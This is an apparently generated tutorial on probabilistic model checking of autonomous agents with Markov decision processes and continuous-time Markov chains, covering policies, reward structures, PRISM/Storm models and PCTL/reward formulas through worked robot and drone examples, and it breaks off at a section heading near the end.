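# Verifying autonomous agents with Markov decision processes and continuous-time Markov chains that carry costs and rewards

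## What the models are and what a check of them claims

Probabilistic model checking uses a mathematical model of a system to calculate how likely the system is to fail and how much time, energy or money it will use. An engineer describes the situations the system can be in and how it moves between them, then adds a requirement, such as that a robot crashes on at most 5% of its missions. Software examines the whole model and returns either yes or no, or the probability itself. Early users applied the technique to randomised network protocols and unreliable hardware. Engineers now also use it on autonomous agents, which are robots, vehicles and programs that act for long stretches without a person approving each step.

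The usual model for an agent that makes decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent chooses actions whose results are partly random. When timing matters and there are no decisions to make, a common model is the continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC), in which faults, repairs and completions happen at given average rates. Both models can carry costs or rewards, which are numbers that add up as the system runs. PRISM and Storm are the best-known programs for analysing such models.

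### States, transitions and the Markov property

A *state* describes everything the model tracks about the system at one moment, such as where a robot is, how much charge it has left and whether it is carrying anything. A *transition* is a move from one state to the next. The simplest model that puts probabilities on transitions is the discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC). Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker define it in *Probabilistic Model Checking* as a tuple (S, s₀, P, L). S is the set of states and s₀ is the state in which the system begins. P is a table in which P(s, s′) is the probability that a system in s will be in s′ one step later. For every s, these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′. L attaches labels such as "crash" or "goal" to states, so a requirement can mention crashes without listing every state in which one has happened.

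The word *Markov* means that P has no place for the past. If Xₙ is the state after n steps, then

Pr(Xₙ₊₁ = s′ | X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ = s) = P(s, s′).

The models assume that the probability of a transition does not depend on how the system reached its current state. A robot that has failed three times at a doorway therefore has the same chance of getting through on its next try as one that has just arrived. If this is false, for example because each failure bends a wheel, the engineer can restore the property by including the number of failures in the state, which makes the model larger. With this property, the probability that a run begins with a given sequence of states is the product of the probabilities of its transitions.

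### Adding choices: the corridor robot

An MDP adds decisions to a DTMC. It is a tuple (S, s₀, A, δ, L), where A is a finite set of actions and δ(s, a) is a probability distribution over next states, defined for each state s and each action a available there. At each step, the agent, or whoever controls the choice, picks an available action, and the next state is drawn at random from δ(s, a). A DTMC is the special case with one available action per state.

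Suppose a robot has to get from one end of a corridor to the other and can try a short route or a long one. Either try may bring it to the goal, end in a crash, or leave it back at the start. The numbers are invented:

| State | Action | Energy units | Next: start | Next: goal | Next: crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | short | 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| start | long | 4 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
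| goal | stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| crash | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows are there because the definition requires every state to have at least one action. A robot that has arrived or crashed stays where it is.

The energy column is a *reward structure*. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines this as a pair of functions (r_S, r_A), where r_S gives a non-negative number to each state and r_A gives one to each pair of a state and an action. Each step the system is in a state adds the state's number to a running total, and each action it takes there adds the pair's number. For the corridor robot, r_A(start, short) = 2, r_A(start, long) = 4, and everything else is zero. Researchers tend to say "reward" even for quantities such as energy, where less is better, though "cost" is clearer for those. A model can have several reward structures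 at once, such as one for energy and another for the number of tries.

### Policies and the chains they induce

A *policy*, often called a strategy or scheduler, is a rule that picks the action. In its general form, it maps the history so far to a probability distribution over the available actions, so its choices may depend on the past and may be random.

The best policy may need memory. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a robot on a grid of six squares three steps to reach a goal. In one square, the best policy is to go east if two steps remain and west if only one remains, because the robot cannot reach the goal in one step by going east. A *memoryless* policy chooses an action from the present state alone, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

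Once a policy has settled every choice, only chance remains, and the MDP has turned into a Markov chain, the *induced chain*. For a memoryless policy σ its transition probabilities are

P_σ(s, s′) = Σₐ σ(s)(a) · δ(s, a)(s′),

that is, the average of the rows of the table, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. If the policy never tosses a coin, one simply crosses out the rows it does not use. A policy with memory needs its memory in the states of the chain. "Short on the first try, long ever after" induces a chain with two versions of start, one for a robot that has not yet tried and one for a robot that has.

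The corridor robot has just two policies that neither remember nor toss coins. Take first the one that always chooses short, and let x be the probability that the robot ever crashes. Either it crashes at once, with probability 0.1, or it finds itself back at the start, with probability 0.2, and there by the Markov property its chance of crashing is x again. So

x = 0.1 + 0.2x, which gives x = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

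The expected energy c satisfies a similar equation. Each try uses 2 units of energy, and with probability 0.2 the robot has to start again, so c = 2 + 0.2c, which gives c = 2.5. For the policy that always chooses long, the equations are x = 0.01 + 0.5x and c = 4 + 0.5c, which give x = 0.02 and c = 8. The long route is about six times safer but uses a little over three times as much energy, partly because the robot needs two tries on average instead of 1.25.

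These costs cover the energy the robot uses until it stops, whether at the goal or in a crash. If it crashes on its first try at the short route, the total is only 2, because this reward structure adds no penalty for damage. An engineer who looked only at expected energy would choose the short route and might even treat a quick crash as an energy saving.

### Whose choices, and which chances

The engineer must decide which uncertainties to model as choices and which as probabilities. In their 2022 review, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use choices for the decisions of a robot's or vehicle's controller, and probabilities for people nearby, noisy sensors, unreliable communication and faulty hardware. In *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska and Parker use probabilities where the distribution is known and choices where the environment is unknown. The actions of someone trying to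 break into the system are also modelled as choices. An engineer can estimate how often a sensor misfires, but any probability assigned to an intelligent attacker's next move is mostly guesswork, and the attacker may change tactics on learning it.

The same MDP supports two different questions, depending on who makes the choices. If the designer makes them, the question is whether *some* policy keeps within the limit, and the software can output that policy for use as a controller. If an adversary makes them, or a component whose behaviour nobody has specified, the question is whether *every* policy does. The 2022 review calls the first problem synthesis and the second verification. With a 5% limit on crashes, synthesis succeeds for the corridor robot, since always choosing the long route gives a crash probability of 0.02, but verification fails, since always choosing the short route gives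 0.125. A single policy settles each question here. Verifying a 20% limit would take more work. Both of these policies respect it, but the algorithm would also have to cover the infinitely many others that switch between the routes or pick one at random.

When the agent and an opponent both have choices to make, MDPs cannot represent the situation faithfully, so the same researchers use stochastic games, in which each player has its own strategy.

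### Continuous time: the field robot

In an MDP or DTMC the clock only counts steps. A CTMC has real time. It is a tuple (S, s₀, R, L) in which R(s, s′) is not a probability but a *rate*, a number of events per hour, say. Write E(s) for the sum of all the rates out of s. Then

- the time the system spends in s before leaving has an exponential distribution: the probability that it is still there after time t is e^(−E(s)·t), and the mean stay is 1/E(s);
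- when it leaves, it goes to s′ with probability R(s, s′)/E(s).

An event with a rate of 1 per hour would occur after an hour on average if nothing else happened first. When several events are possible, the first to occur determines the next state. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker illustrate this in *PRISM* with a control system whose three sensors each last a month on average. The rate of the next sensor failure is three times that of a single sensor while all three work, and twice that of a single sensor after one has failed. The system also has a processor that suffers a temporary fault about once a day and takes 30 seconds on average to reboot, so one model includes events on very different timescales.

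The second running example is a robot that does a job in a field. While it works, it can have a recoverable fault, finish the job, or suffer a loss that ends the mission.

| State | Power drawn | Rates out, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| working | 100 W | to recovering 1, to done 0.96, to lost 0.04 |
| recovering | 40 W | to working 4 |
| done | 0 W | none |
| lost | 0 W | none |

Each fault, that is, each transition from working to recovering, also costs 5 Wh at once.

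The rates out of the working state add up to 2 per hour, so a period of work lasts half an hour on average. It ends in a fault with probability 0.5, in completion with probability 0.48 and in loss with probability 0.02. A recovery takes a quarter of an hour on average. Because these times are exponentially distributed, the Markov property also applies to elapsed time. A robot that has worked for an hour without a fault is exactly as likely to have one in the next minute as a robot that has just started. This assumption fits faults caused by stray radio glitches fairly well, but it fits those caused by worn bearings poorly.

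A CTMC can have costs on both states and transitions, and the field robot's model has both. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, a state's cost builds up at a rate, so t time units in a state with reward r add r × t to the total. A transition's cost is added all at once when the transition occurs. An average stint of work therefore uses 100 W × 0.5 h = 50 Wh. A fault uses 5 Wh immediately and, on average, another 40 W × 0.25 h = 10 Wh during recovery.

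The field robot follows a fixed program and makes no choices, so a chain is enough to model it. Models with both rates and choices are called continuous-time MDPs. They are harder to handle, partly because a policy may also depend on how much time has passed, which makes the set of possible policies uncountable, as Baier, Hermanns and Katoen point out in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*.

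### What a check adds to running tests

A model checker needs two inputs, a model and a property. Engineers write the property in a *temporal logic*, a formal notation for statements about what happens eventually, always, or before something else. Probabilistic versions add bounds such as "with probability at most 0.05". *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three steps. First, the software builds all the states and transitions from a compact description. Second, it reduces the question to equations like x = 0.1 + 0.2x, but possibly with millions of unknowns, and solves them. Third, if the user wants it, the software extracts further information, such as the policy that achieves the best value. The paper's example is a cooperative children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard.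 Dice rolls determine the chances, and the players have a choice only when the dice show a basket, which lets them take any fruit. The computation covers all of the full game's roughly 22,500 states.

This coverage is model checking's main advantage over testing. If the corridor robot takes the long route 100 times, with a crash probability of 0.02 each time, there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that a tester sees no crash. Simulated runs are easier to do, but the result is still an average over samples. The model checker calculates the probability from the equations, up to the precision of the arithmetic. Tests also cover only one policy at a time, and no number of them can establish a result for every policy.

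Mathematical analysis by hand can also be wrong. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker describe a PRISM study of a design that gets dependable results from unreliable logic gates by running many copies in parallel. The study revealed an error in an earlier pen-and-paper analysis, which had overestimated the reliability in some cases and underestimated it in others.

Unlike the computation, a test uses the actual robot. PRISM's manual describes the tool's job as analysing properties "automatically against the model", so any verdict applies only to the model. Suppose the long route really ends in a crash on 3% of tries rather than 1%, with correspondingly fewer successes. Always choosing long then leads to a crash with probability 0.03/0.5 = 0.06, and the robot breaks the 5% limit that the model satisfied. The software computed correctly from a wrong input, the 0.01. A missing state does the same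 harm but is harder to notice. If the model has no state for a child in the corridor, the computation leaves that case out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists inaccurate formal models among the weak points of efforts to verify agents built on language models, which are much less regular than a robot in a corridor.

### From machine repair to language models

MDPs come from operations research. Baier and colleagues trace them to a problem that Richard Bellman posed in 1957 about a machine that produces perfect or defective items and sometimes breaks down. The problem is to decide when to inspect the machine, when to repair it and when to wait. Each choice has a cost, so costs were part of the theory from the beginning. Computer scientists arrived at the same models from logic. According to Kwiatkowska and Parker, the first algorithms for probabilistic model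 checking date from the 1980s and at first checked only whether something happens with probability 1 or 0. Methods for computing the probabilities in between came later, but the first tools strong enough for industrial use appeared only in the 2000s.

PRISM is an open-source probabilistic model checker. According to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024), in *PRISM*, its development began at Birmingham in 1998 and its first public release came in 2001. Its plain text language for describing models has become a de facto standard that other tools also read. By 2024 its developers had counted more than 400 case studies, on subjects from Bluetooth to football tactics. PRISM 4.11 came out on 9 October 2026. A group at RWTH Aachen University released another checker, Storm, with *A Storm is Coming* (2017) after five years of in-house development, having found most existing open-source checkers too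 rigid for trying out new algorithms. Storm handles Markov chains and MDPs in both discrete and continuous time. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, stress that users can swap its solvers and control it from Python.

Work on robots began with planning, where the aim is to find the policy that finishes the task most reliably, together with a guarantee. Researchers have since applied probabilistic model checking to mobile robots on long deployments, robot swarms and underwater vehicles. Language-model agents are the newest subject. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as the policy in an MDP and checks the resulting chain with Storm. Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found 38 studies on specifying, verifying or enforcing the safety of language-model agents'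 actions. They found no system among these that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task.

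## Choosing the type of model and its states

Before computing anything, an engineer must choose a type of model and decide what its states record. Richer types of model can represent more of an agent's situation, but they take longer to check, and for some of them no algorithm can answer every question. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends the model that suits the application over the most expressive one.

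### From the agent to a type of model

Storm's *Models*, a page of that checker's documentation, sorts models by whether time is discrete or continuous and by whether they contain open choices. With agents, it also matters what the agent can see and whether anyone is working against it. An engineer can settle the type by asking:

1. Are there choices left open? A choice is open if the designer still has to make it, or if nobody can say how likely each option is. If there are none, a Markov chain is enough.
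2. Does elapsed time matter, or only the order of events? If only the order matters, discrete steps will do.
3. Can the agent see its state? If it has to act on incomplete information, the model should limit its policies accordingly.
4. Is there an opponent? If two parties choose with conflicting aims, the model has to keep their choices apart.

| Model | When it fits | What it gains | What it costs |
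|---|---|---|---|
| DTMC | No open choices, order of events is enough | The simplest equations, one answer per question | Covers one policy in a fully specified environment |
| MDP | Open choices, visible state, no separate opponent | Best and worst values over all policies | All choices belong to one side, and time is a count of steps |
| CTMC | No open choices, events compete in real time | Deadlines, and faults and repairs at given rates | Every delay is exponential |
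| Continuous-time MDP | Open choices and competing events | Decisions and rates in one model | Exponential delays, and policies that may depend on the clock |
| Partially observable MDP | The agent sees only part of the state | Policies that the agent can really carry out | Undecidable in general without a time limit |
| Stochastic game | Several parties choose | Guarantees that hold whatever the opponent does | Slower algorithms, so smaller models |

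Many questions about time can be answered without a continuous-time model. If an engineer only wants the mean duration of a mission, each action in an MDP can carry its mean duration as a cost. The model has to represent time explicitly when there is a deadline, or when several events are pending and the first to occur determines what happens next. A discrete-time model can still represent a deadline with a variable that counts down.

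### What exponential delays assume

An exponential distribution has a single parameter, so its mean determines the whole distribution. The durations it produces vary more than those of most inspection rounds. Under the exponential assumption, a task with a mean length of one hour lasts more than two hours with probability e^(−2), or 13.5%, and finishes within six minutes with probability 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

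Engineers can narrow the spread by splitting the task into *phases*. Suppose the hour consists of ten phases in a row, each exponential with a mean of six minutes. Phases then finish at a rate of 10 per hour, so two hours is time enough for 20 on average. The task is still running after two hours only if fewer than ten have finished, which has probability

Σₖ₌₀⁹ e^(−20) · 20ᵏ / k! ≈ 0.005,

or 0.5%. The chance of finishing within six minutes drops to about one in nine million. A task of truly fixed length would never exceed two hours, and phases approach that case slowly. With n phases the standard deviation is 1/√n hours, which is 19 minutes for ten phases and still 6 minutes for a hundred. Each phase is also an extra state, and two robots working at the same time with ten phases each need 100 combinations.

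Whether the extra states are worth adding depends on the property being checked. The field robot's recoveries use 10 Wh on average whatever the shape of the distribution, because average energy use depends only on their mean length. The shape does affect the chance that the robot finishes before dark. With phases, the modeller must also decide whether a fault in the seventh phase sends the robot back to the first. A single exponential delay avoids this decision, because the remaining time has the same distribution whether the robot resumes the job or restarts it.

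If fixed durations are essential, engineers can use probabilistic timed automata, which are MDPs with real-valued clocks. As Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain, the software checks such a model by first converting it into a finite, discrete-time one, so precise timing also adds states.

### When the agent cannot see its state

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds to an MDP a finite set of observations and a function that gives each state its observation. The agent sees only the observation. States with the same observation must offer the same actions, since otherwise the agent could tell them apart by the actions available. A policy must also treat two histories the same way if they have the same sequence of observations and actions.

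Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid whose sensors cannot distinguish two of the squares. If the robot always goes east when it gets that observation, or always goes south, it has no chance of reaching its goal while avoiding a hazard. A policy with memory can do better by going east twice, which makes it more likely that the robot is in the second of the two squares, and then turning south.

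Such a policy tracks a *belief*, which gives a probability for each state the agent might be in. Software can treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP, but there are uncountably many of them. If the number of steps is limited, only finitely many beliefs can arise from a given start, and the problem is solvable. Without a limit, general questions are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can correctly determine for every POMDP whether some policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9. PRISM therefore computes values for a finite selection of beliefs and returns a lower and an upper bound. If the bounds are too far apart, the user can refine the selection and try again. Other methods search only among policies with limited memory.

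An ordinary MDP of the same agent can still be useful for verification. Every policy available to an agent with poor sensors is also a policy of the MDP, so if the probability of a crash is at most 5% under every policy of the MDP, the same bound holds for every policy based on the sensors. When used for synthesis, the MDP may overestimate how well the real agent can do, because the best policy may depend on information that the agent will never have.

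### When somebody else is choosing too

In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a model in which a human operator chooses a robot's direction and the robot chooses its speed. Analysis of a larger such game, for a surveillance drone, showed how mission time traded off against the chance of straying into restricted zones as the operator's accuracy varied.

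In concurrent games, players move at the same time without knowing each other's choices, so a player may need to act at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. The usual algorithm solves a small optimisation problem for every state in each iteration, whereas for an MDP it only compares the available actions. When players' goals differ but are not opposed, other methods look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

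Before building a game, it is worth checking an ordinary MDP twice, once with the designer controlling every choice to find the highest achievable probability of success, and once with the opponent controlling every choice to find the lowest. The game's value lies between these two probabilities, so if both meet the required probability, or both miss it, the game would give the same verdict.

### Writing the states down

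Nobody lists the states of a large model by hand. In the PRISM language, the engineer declares variables, and a state is one assignment of values to all of them. The corridor robot needs a single variable:

```
mdp

module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 start, 1 goal, 2 crash
  [short] s=0 -> 0.2:(s'=0) + 0.7:(s'=1)  + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [long]  s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.49:(s'=1) + 0.01:(s'=2);
  [stay]  s>0 -> true;
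endmodule

label "goal"  = s=1;
label "crash" = s=2;
```

Each line that starts with a bracket is a command. The bracket holds the name of the action, which is available when the condition before the arrow is true. The part after the arrow lists the outcomes with their probabilities, and a prime marks the new value of a variable. In state 0 the conditions of `short` and `long` are both true, which in an MDP creates a choice between them.

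The first word of the file sets the model type, which can change the result. According to PRISM's manual, when the conditions of several commands hold at once in a DTMC, the choice among them is made uniformly at random. If the engineer wrote `dtmc` instead of `mdp`, the corridor robot would toss a fair coin before each try. The equation for its crash probability would become x = 0.055 + 0.35x, which gives 0.085. That is correct for a robot that tosses a coin, but it doesn't show that a good policy lowers the probability to 0.02 or that a bad one raises it to 0.125.

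Larger models have several modules, usually one for each component. Commands with the same action name in different modules happen together, and only when the conditions of both hold. A battery that starts with 99 units of energy can therefore go into a module of its own:

```
module battery
  b : [0..99] init 99;
  [short] b>=2 -> (b'=b-2);
  [long]  b>=4 -> (b'=b-4);
endmodule
```

The robot can now take the long route only if it has four units left. With three units it has to take the short one, because the model contains no command for waiting. With one unit it can do nothing. PRISM adds a transition from this dead-end state back to itself and prints a warning. The engineer should take the warning seriously, because a robot stranded with a low battery never crashes and so satisfies any requirement that only limits crashes.

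### How the number of states grows

The two variables of the corridor robot with a battery have 3 × 100 = 300 combinations. Only 148 of them can occur, since the charge is always odd and the robot cannot arrive or crash before using any energy. Such reductions seldom offset the rapid growth in the number of states as variables are added, which is known as *state explosion*. Ten yes/no variables, such as whether each of ten doors is open, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Adding a battery with 100 levels raises the total to 102,400, and each further door doubles it.

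*Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, a University of Glasgow study by Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues, gives a good idea of the practical limits. It models a drone that searches a grid for objects, carries them to a depot and returns to base to recharge. In the first of six scenarios, the drone follows a fixed program on a 7 × 4 grid. The next three add one choice each for the controller: when to recharge, which path to search, and whether to run the sensors at high or low power. The last two scenarios have two drones, and in the sixth, one of them may wait at the base.

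The researchers still used an MDP for the fixed program because the time each action takes was uncertain, and they modelled it as a nondeterministic choice. To reduce the number of states, they fixed the objects' positions in each model. There are 378 ways to place two objects on 28 cells, so they checked 378 models of about 200,000 states each and averaged the results.

In the second scenario, PRISM computed when the drone should recharge to minimise the expected mission time. Across six layouts of base, depot and objects, that time was 39% to 60% shorter than when the drone always recharged at a set battery level. The probability of success rose from about 0.95 to about 0.98. Some of the gain may not carry over to a real drone, because PRISM optimised each policy for known object positions, so the policy could time recharging around objects that a searching drone has not yet found.

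Once the controller also chose the path, a model with known object positions became trivial, since the best policy was to fly straight to the objects. A POMDP would have hidden the positions, but PRISM's early POMDP implementation could not handle a model that large. Giaquinta and colleagues kept an MDP and modelled the chance of finding an object rather than its position. If the objects are equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of finding one in an unsearched cell is the number of objects left divided by the number of unsearched cells. One yes/no variable per cell can then represent everything the drone knows. This works because the drone's belief depends only on where it has looked and what it has found. It would fail with a sensor that sometimes misses an object, unless the states also recorded how often the drone had searched each cell.

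The table gives the results for one object, with mission times in the model's own units.

| What the controller chooses | Grid | States | Expected mission time | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path and recharging | 4 × 4 | 403,298 | 24.00 | 1.2 s |
| Path and recharging | 5 × 4 | 5,332,892 | 29.20 | 15 s |
| Path and recharging | 6 × 4 | 64,541,199 | 34.33 | 197 s |
| Also sensor power | 4 × 4 | 27,587,864 | 20.50 | 84 s |
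| Paths of two drones | 4 × 4 | 15,555,103 | 17.50 | 53 s |
| Paths of two drones | 5 × 4 | 293,118,691 | 20.40 | 1,069 s |
| Two drones, one may wait | 5 × 4 | 691,136,157 | 20.36 | 14,671 s |

Adding four cells to the grid multiplies the number of states by 12 or 13 with one drone and by about 19 with two. Adding control of the sensors multiplies it by 68 on the 4 × 4 grid, although this adds only one yes/no variable. This is probably because a drone can then cross a cell without searching it, so many more patterns of searched and unsearched cells can occur. The largest model, for two drones on 20 cells, has 4.8 billion transitions and took about four hours.

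These figures already reflect two simplifications. The return to base is a single transition with the appropriate time and energy, and the model excludes any move from which the drone could not get home. Together, these cut the number of states for two objects on the 5 × 4 grid from 24.3 million to 11.8 million. Because the nondeterministic choices now belonged to the controller, they could no longer also represent uncertain action times. Separating the two would have required a stochastic game, and the software for games did not scale to models of this size. The synthesised policies therefore lack the protection against unlucky timing that the analysis of the fixed program had.

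### States from maps, programs and diagrams

Engineers can also generate a model from existing material, such as a map, a program or a design diagram, or learn one from recordings of the agent at work.

Models for robots that run errands in buildings are usually built from a topological map, a network of places joined by routes. Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, turn such a map into an MDP in which driving along a route is an action. Each route has an expected travel time and a set of probabilities for where the robot ends up, including getting stuck beyond recovery. Both depend on the time of day and come from the robot's records of earlier trips. Robots planned with this model for more than eight months of combined running time. *The STRANDS Project* (2016), which describes the wider project, reports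 that the resulting policies steer robots away from areas where they had trouble before. A newer planner, in *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (2026), uses a map with a distribution of travel times for each route.

The states of a model need to be chosen carefully, as the example of a locked door shows. In the model of Lacerda and colleagues, a robot has to check a door before driving through it, and a failed action counts as impossible for the rest of the task because the robot's low-level software has already made any sensible retries. If the model instead gave a locked door a fresh 70% chance of being open at every check, a policy that kept checking would get through with certainty, and the verification software would report a guarantee that would not hold for a real robot. Statistical tests on logs of past runs can check for such mistakes.

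If the agent is a program, its source code can supply the states. Belief-desire-intention languages describe an agent by what it believes, what it wants to achieve and which plans it has begun. In *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues translate one such language, Can, into MDPs that PRISM and Storm can check. A state consists of the pending events, the current beliefs and the unfinished plans. The model leaves open which event to take up, which plan to use for it and which unfinished plan to advance next, and it assigns probabilities to the outcomes of actions.

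In one example, a robot has to wrap two products before they spoil and then move them to storage. With the expensive wrapping, wrapping and moving each succeed 90% of the time, so the highest probability of handling both products successfully is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The cheap wrapping lowers both success rates to 70%, and using it for one product lowers the probability to 0.3969. The lowest probability is 0, because a badly ordered schedule misses the deadlines.

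In the second example, a rover has to visit two sites. Every move succeeds, yet the lowest probability of completing the mission is again 0. The rover can drive to the first site, switch to its other task before doing the experiment, drive to the second site and switch back. The Can language discards a plan that has failed, so the rover eventually has no plans left for moving. A programmer could run the rover many times without seeing this failure, since any sensible scheduler avoids it. The MDP includes it because it leaves the order of execution open.

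Robot designers often draw their controllers as state machines. In *RoboCertProb*, Ye and Woodcock (2024) define how diagrams in the RoboChart notation correspond to DTMCs and MDPs, and they have applied the method to a painting robot and to a farm robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light. A state of the Markov model contains the diagram's variables and bookkeeping, such as a counter for the current position in the diagram and a lock that stops a machine from starting a second transition before finishing the first. Nothing outside a PRISM model can act on it, so the designer also has to describe any inputs from the environment, and these descriptions become additional modules.

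The bookkeeping can turn one arrow in the diagram into several transitions in the Markov model. In Ye and Woodcock's example of a robot walking at random along a line, the arrow that turns the robot back at the end of the line becomes four transitions. The steps in a requirement such as "within 10 steps" are then internal operations, which have no fixed relation to the robot's movements or to seconds, so they advise against step limits in specifications.

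## Attaching costs and writing safety properties

After defining the states, an engineer has to assign numbers to the resources the agent uses and write each requirement as a formula that software can check. Both usually take only a few lines. Mistakes are easy to miss because a slightly wrong formula still produces a plausible number.

### Costs on states, actions and transitions

In the PRISM language, costs go in blocks of their own, outside the modules. The corridor robot could have two:

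```
rewards "energy"
  [short] true : 2;
  [long]  true : 4;
endrewards

rewards "tries"
  [short] true : 1;
  [long]  true : 1;
endrewards
```

A line that starts with an action name in brackets adds its amount each time the robot takes that action in a state where the condition holds. A line without brackets is a state reward, which an MDP adds once for every step spent in the state. According to PRISM's *Costs and rewards*, if several lines apply at once, their amounts add up. Empty brackets match only transitions that have no action name, so `[] true : 1` would not count any of the corridor robot's tries.

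In a DTMC, a reward can depend on both the start and end states of a transition, but in an MDP, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues define it, the reward depends only on the state and the action. The engineer therefore cannot directly assign damage only to tries that end in a crash. If a crash does damage worth 50, one solution is to assign each try its average damage, which is 0.1 × 50 = 5 for a short try and 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 for a long one. If the robot always chooses short, the total expected damage d satisfies d = 5 + 0.2d, so d = 6.25, which equals the crash probability of 0.125 times 50. Another solution is to add a state between start and crash, assign the damage of 50 to it, and have the robot leave it after one step.

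The field robot needs both kinds of cost that a CTMC allows. If the model gives the transition from working to recovering the name `fault`, the block is:

```
rewards "energy"
  s=0 : 100;        // working
  s=1 : 40;         // recovering
  [fault] true : 5;
endrewards
```

The first two numbers are rates, so they have to match the model's unit of time. If transition rates are per hour, power in watts gives energy in watt-hours. If someone converts the transition rates to per minute but leaves 100 and 40 unchanged, the energy for working and recovering will be 60 times too high, while the 5 Wh per fault stays correct. The line `true : 1` measures elapsed time in a CTMC but counts steps in an MDP.

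### One structure for each quantity

It is tempting to add energy and damage together and look at a single total. With damage at 50, the total is 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75 if the robot always chooses short and 8 + 1 = 9 if it always chooses long. The two routes look almost equal, although one leads to a crash six times as often as the other. Separate structures keep this difference visible, and they let the engineer set a limit for each quantity in its own unit. (How to choose the weights in a sum is a problem in itself.)

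A property selects a reward structure by name, as in `R{"energy"}`. If the name is missing, PRISM uses the first reward structure in the file, so reordering the structures can change a result without warning.

### When a budget belongs in the state

A reward structure gives average costs, which do not limit the cost of any single run. A robot that always takes the long route uses 8 units of battery on average. If it starts with exactly 8 units, it has enough for two tries, and with probability 0.5² = 0.25 both fail, leaving it at the start with an empty battery.

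If the energy limit is hard, the remaining energy should be a variable in the state, like the battery in the previous section. The requirement is then about probability, and a policy can depend on the remaining charge. With 8 units, always choosing the long route gets the robot to the goal with probability 0.735, and always choosing the short route does so with probability 0.874. The best policy takes the long route first and then the short one for as long as the charge lasts, which gives 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.91.

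Storing a quantity in the state makes the model larger, so it makes sense to do this only for quantities that have a hard limit or that change what the agent can do next, and to leave the rest as rewards. The same method works for time. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, add a step counter to every state, which turns questions about the first k steps into questions about reaching a target.

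In a CTMC the energy used so far can be any real number, so a counter cannot track it. *Model Checking Markov Reward Models with Impulse Rewards* gives two numerical algorithms for computing the probability of reaching a goal within both a time limit and a cost limit, in models that have one-off costs as well as costs on states.

### Formulas for probabilities

The basic notation for discrete-time models is *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). A typical formula is

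`P<=0.05 [ F "crash" ]`

The part in square brackets is a *path formula*, which is true or false for a single run. The whole formula is true in a state if the runs that start there satisfy the path formula with a probability within the bound. PCTL builds path formulas from three operators:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds in the next state.
- φ₁ U≤k φ₂ ("bounded until"): φ₂ holds after at most k steps, and φ₁ holds in every state before that.
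- φ₁ U φ₂ ("until"): the same without a limit on the number of steps.

Two abbreviations cover most safety requirements. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") means that φ holds in every state of a run. A run either crashes at some point or never does, so `P>=0.95 [ G !"crash" ]` and `P<=0.05 [ F "crash" ]` are equivalent.

"Until" also requires φ₂ to happen. For example, a robot might be required not to drive through a door before checking it. If this rule is written as `!"drive" U "checked"`, a run in which the robot never goes near the door violates it. The "weak until" operator W avoids this because it also accepts runs in which φ₁ holds forever.

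Each P in PCTL contains one temporal operator. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) lets the engineer combine several. `P>=0.9 [ F ("a" & F "b") ]` requires a robot to visit `a` and later `b` with probability at least 0.9, and `G F "a"` describes a patrol that keeps returning to `a`. PCTL can imitate some of these formulas by nesting one P inside another, but in an MDP the meaning changes because, as Forejt and colleagues warn, each P considers all policies separately. The formula `P>=0.9 [ F P>=0.99 [ G !"crash" ] ]` requires the robot to reach, with probability at least 0.9, a state from which every policy avoids a crash with probability at least 0.99, including policies that the robot would never follow.

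### Formulas for costs

The operator R works like P but puts a bound on an expected cost. For a run that starts in s₀, takes action a₀, moves to s₁ and so on, it can refer to three quantities:

- I=k ("instantaneous"): r_S(sₖ), the state reward at step k.
- C≤k ("cumulative"): Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ (r_S(sᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)), the total over the first k steps.
- F φ ("reachability"): the same sum up to the first state in which φ holds, or infinity if there is no such state.

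If the corridor robot always chooses short, `R{"energy"}=? [ C<=2 ]` gives 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4. The `=?` form returns the value instead of comparing it with a limit. For the same reward structure, `R{"energy"}=? [ I=2 ]` gives 0, because instantaneous rewards come only from states, and all the robot's energy costs are attached to actions.

The reachability form leaves out the reward of the target state. Engineers sometimes overlook this and write the damage of 50 as a state reward on crash. A formula that counts cost until the robot reaches the goal or crashes then omits the damage. PRISM also has a form `C` without a limit, which adds up costs forever, so it would add 50 again at every step after the crash and return infinity.

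### Real time and the long run

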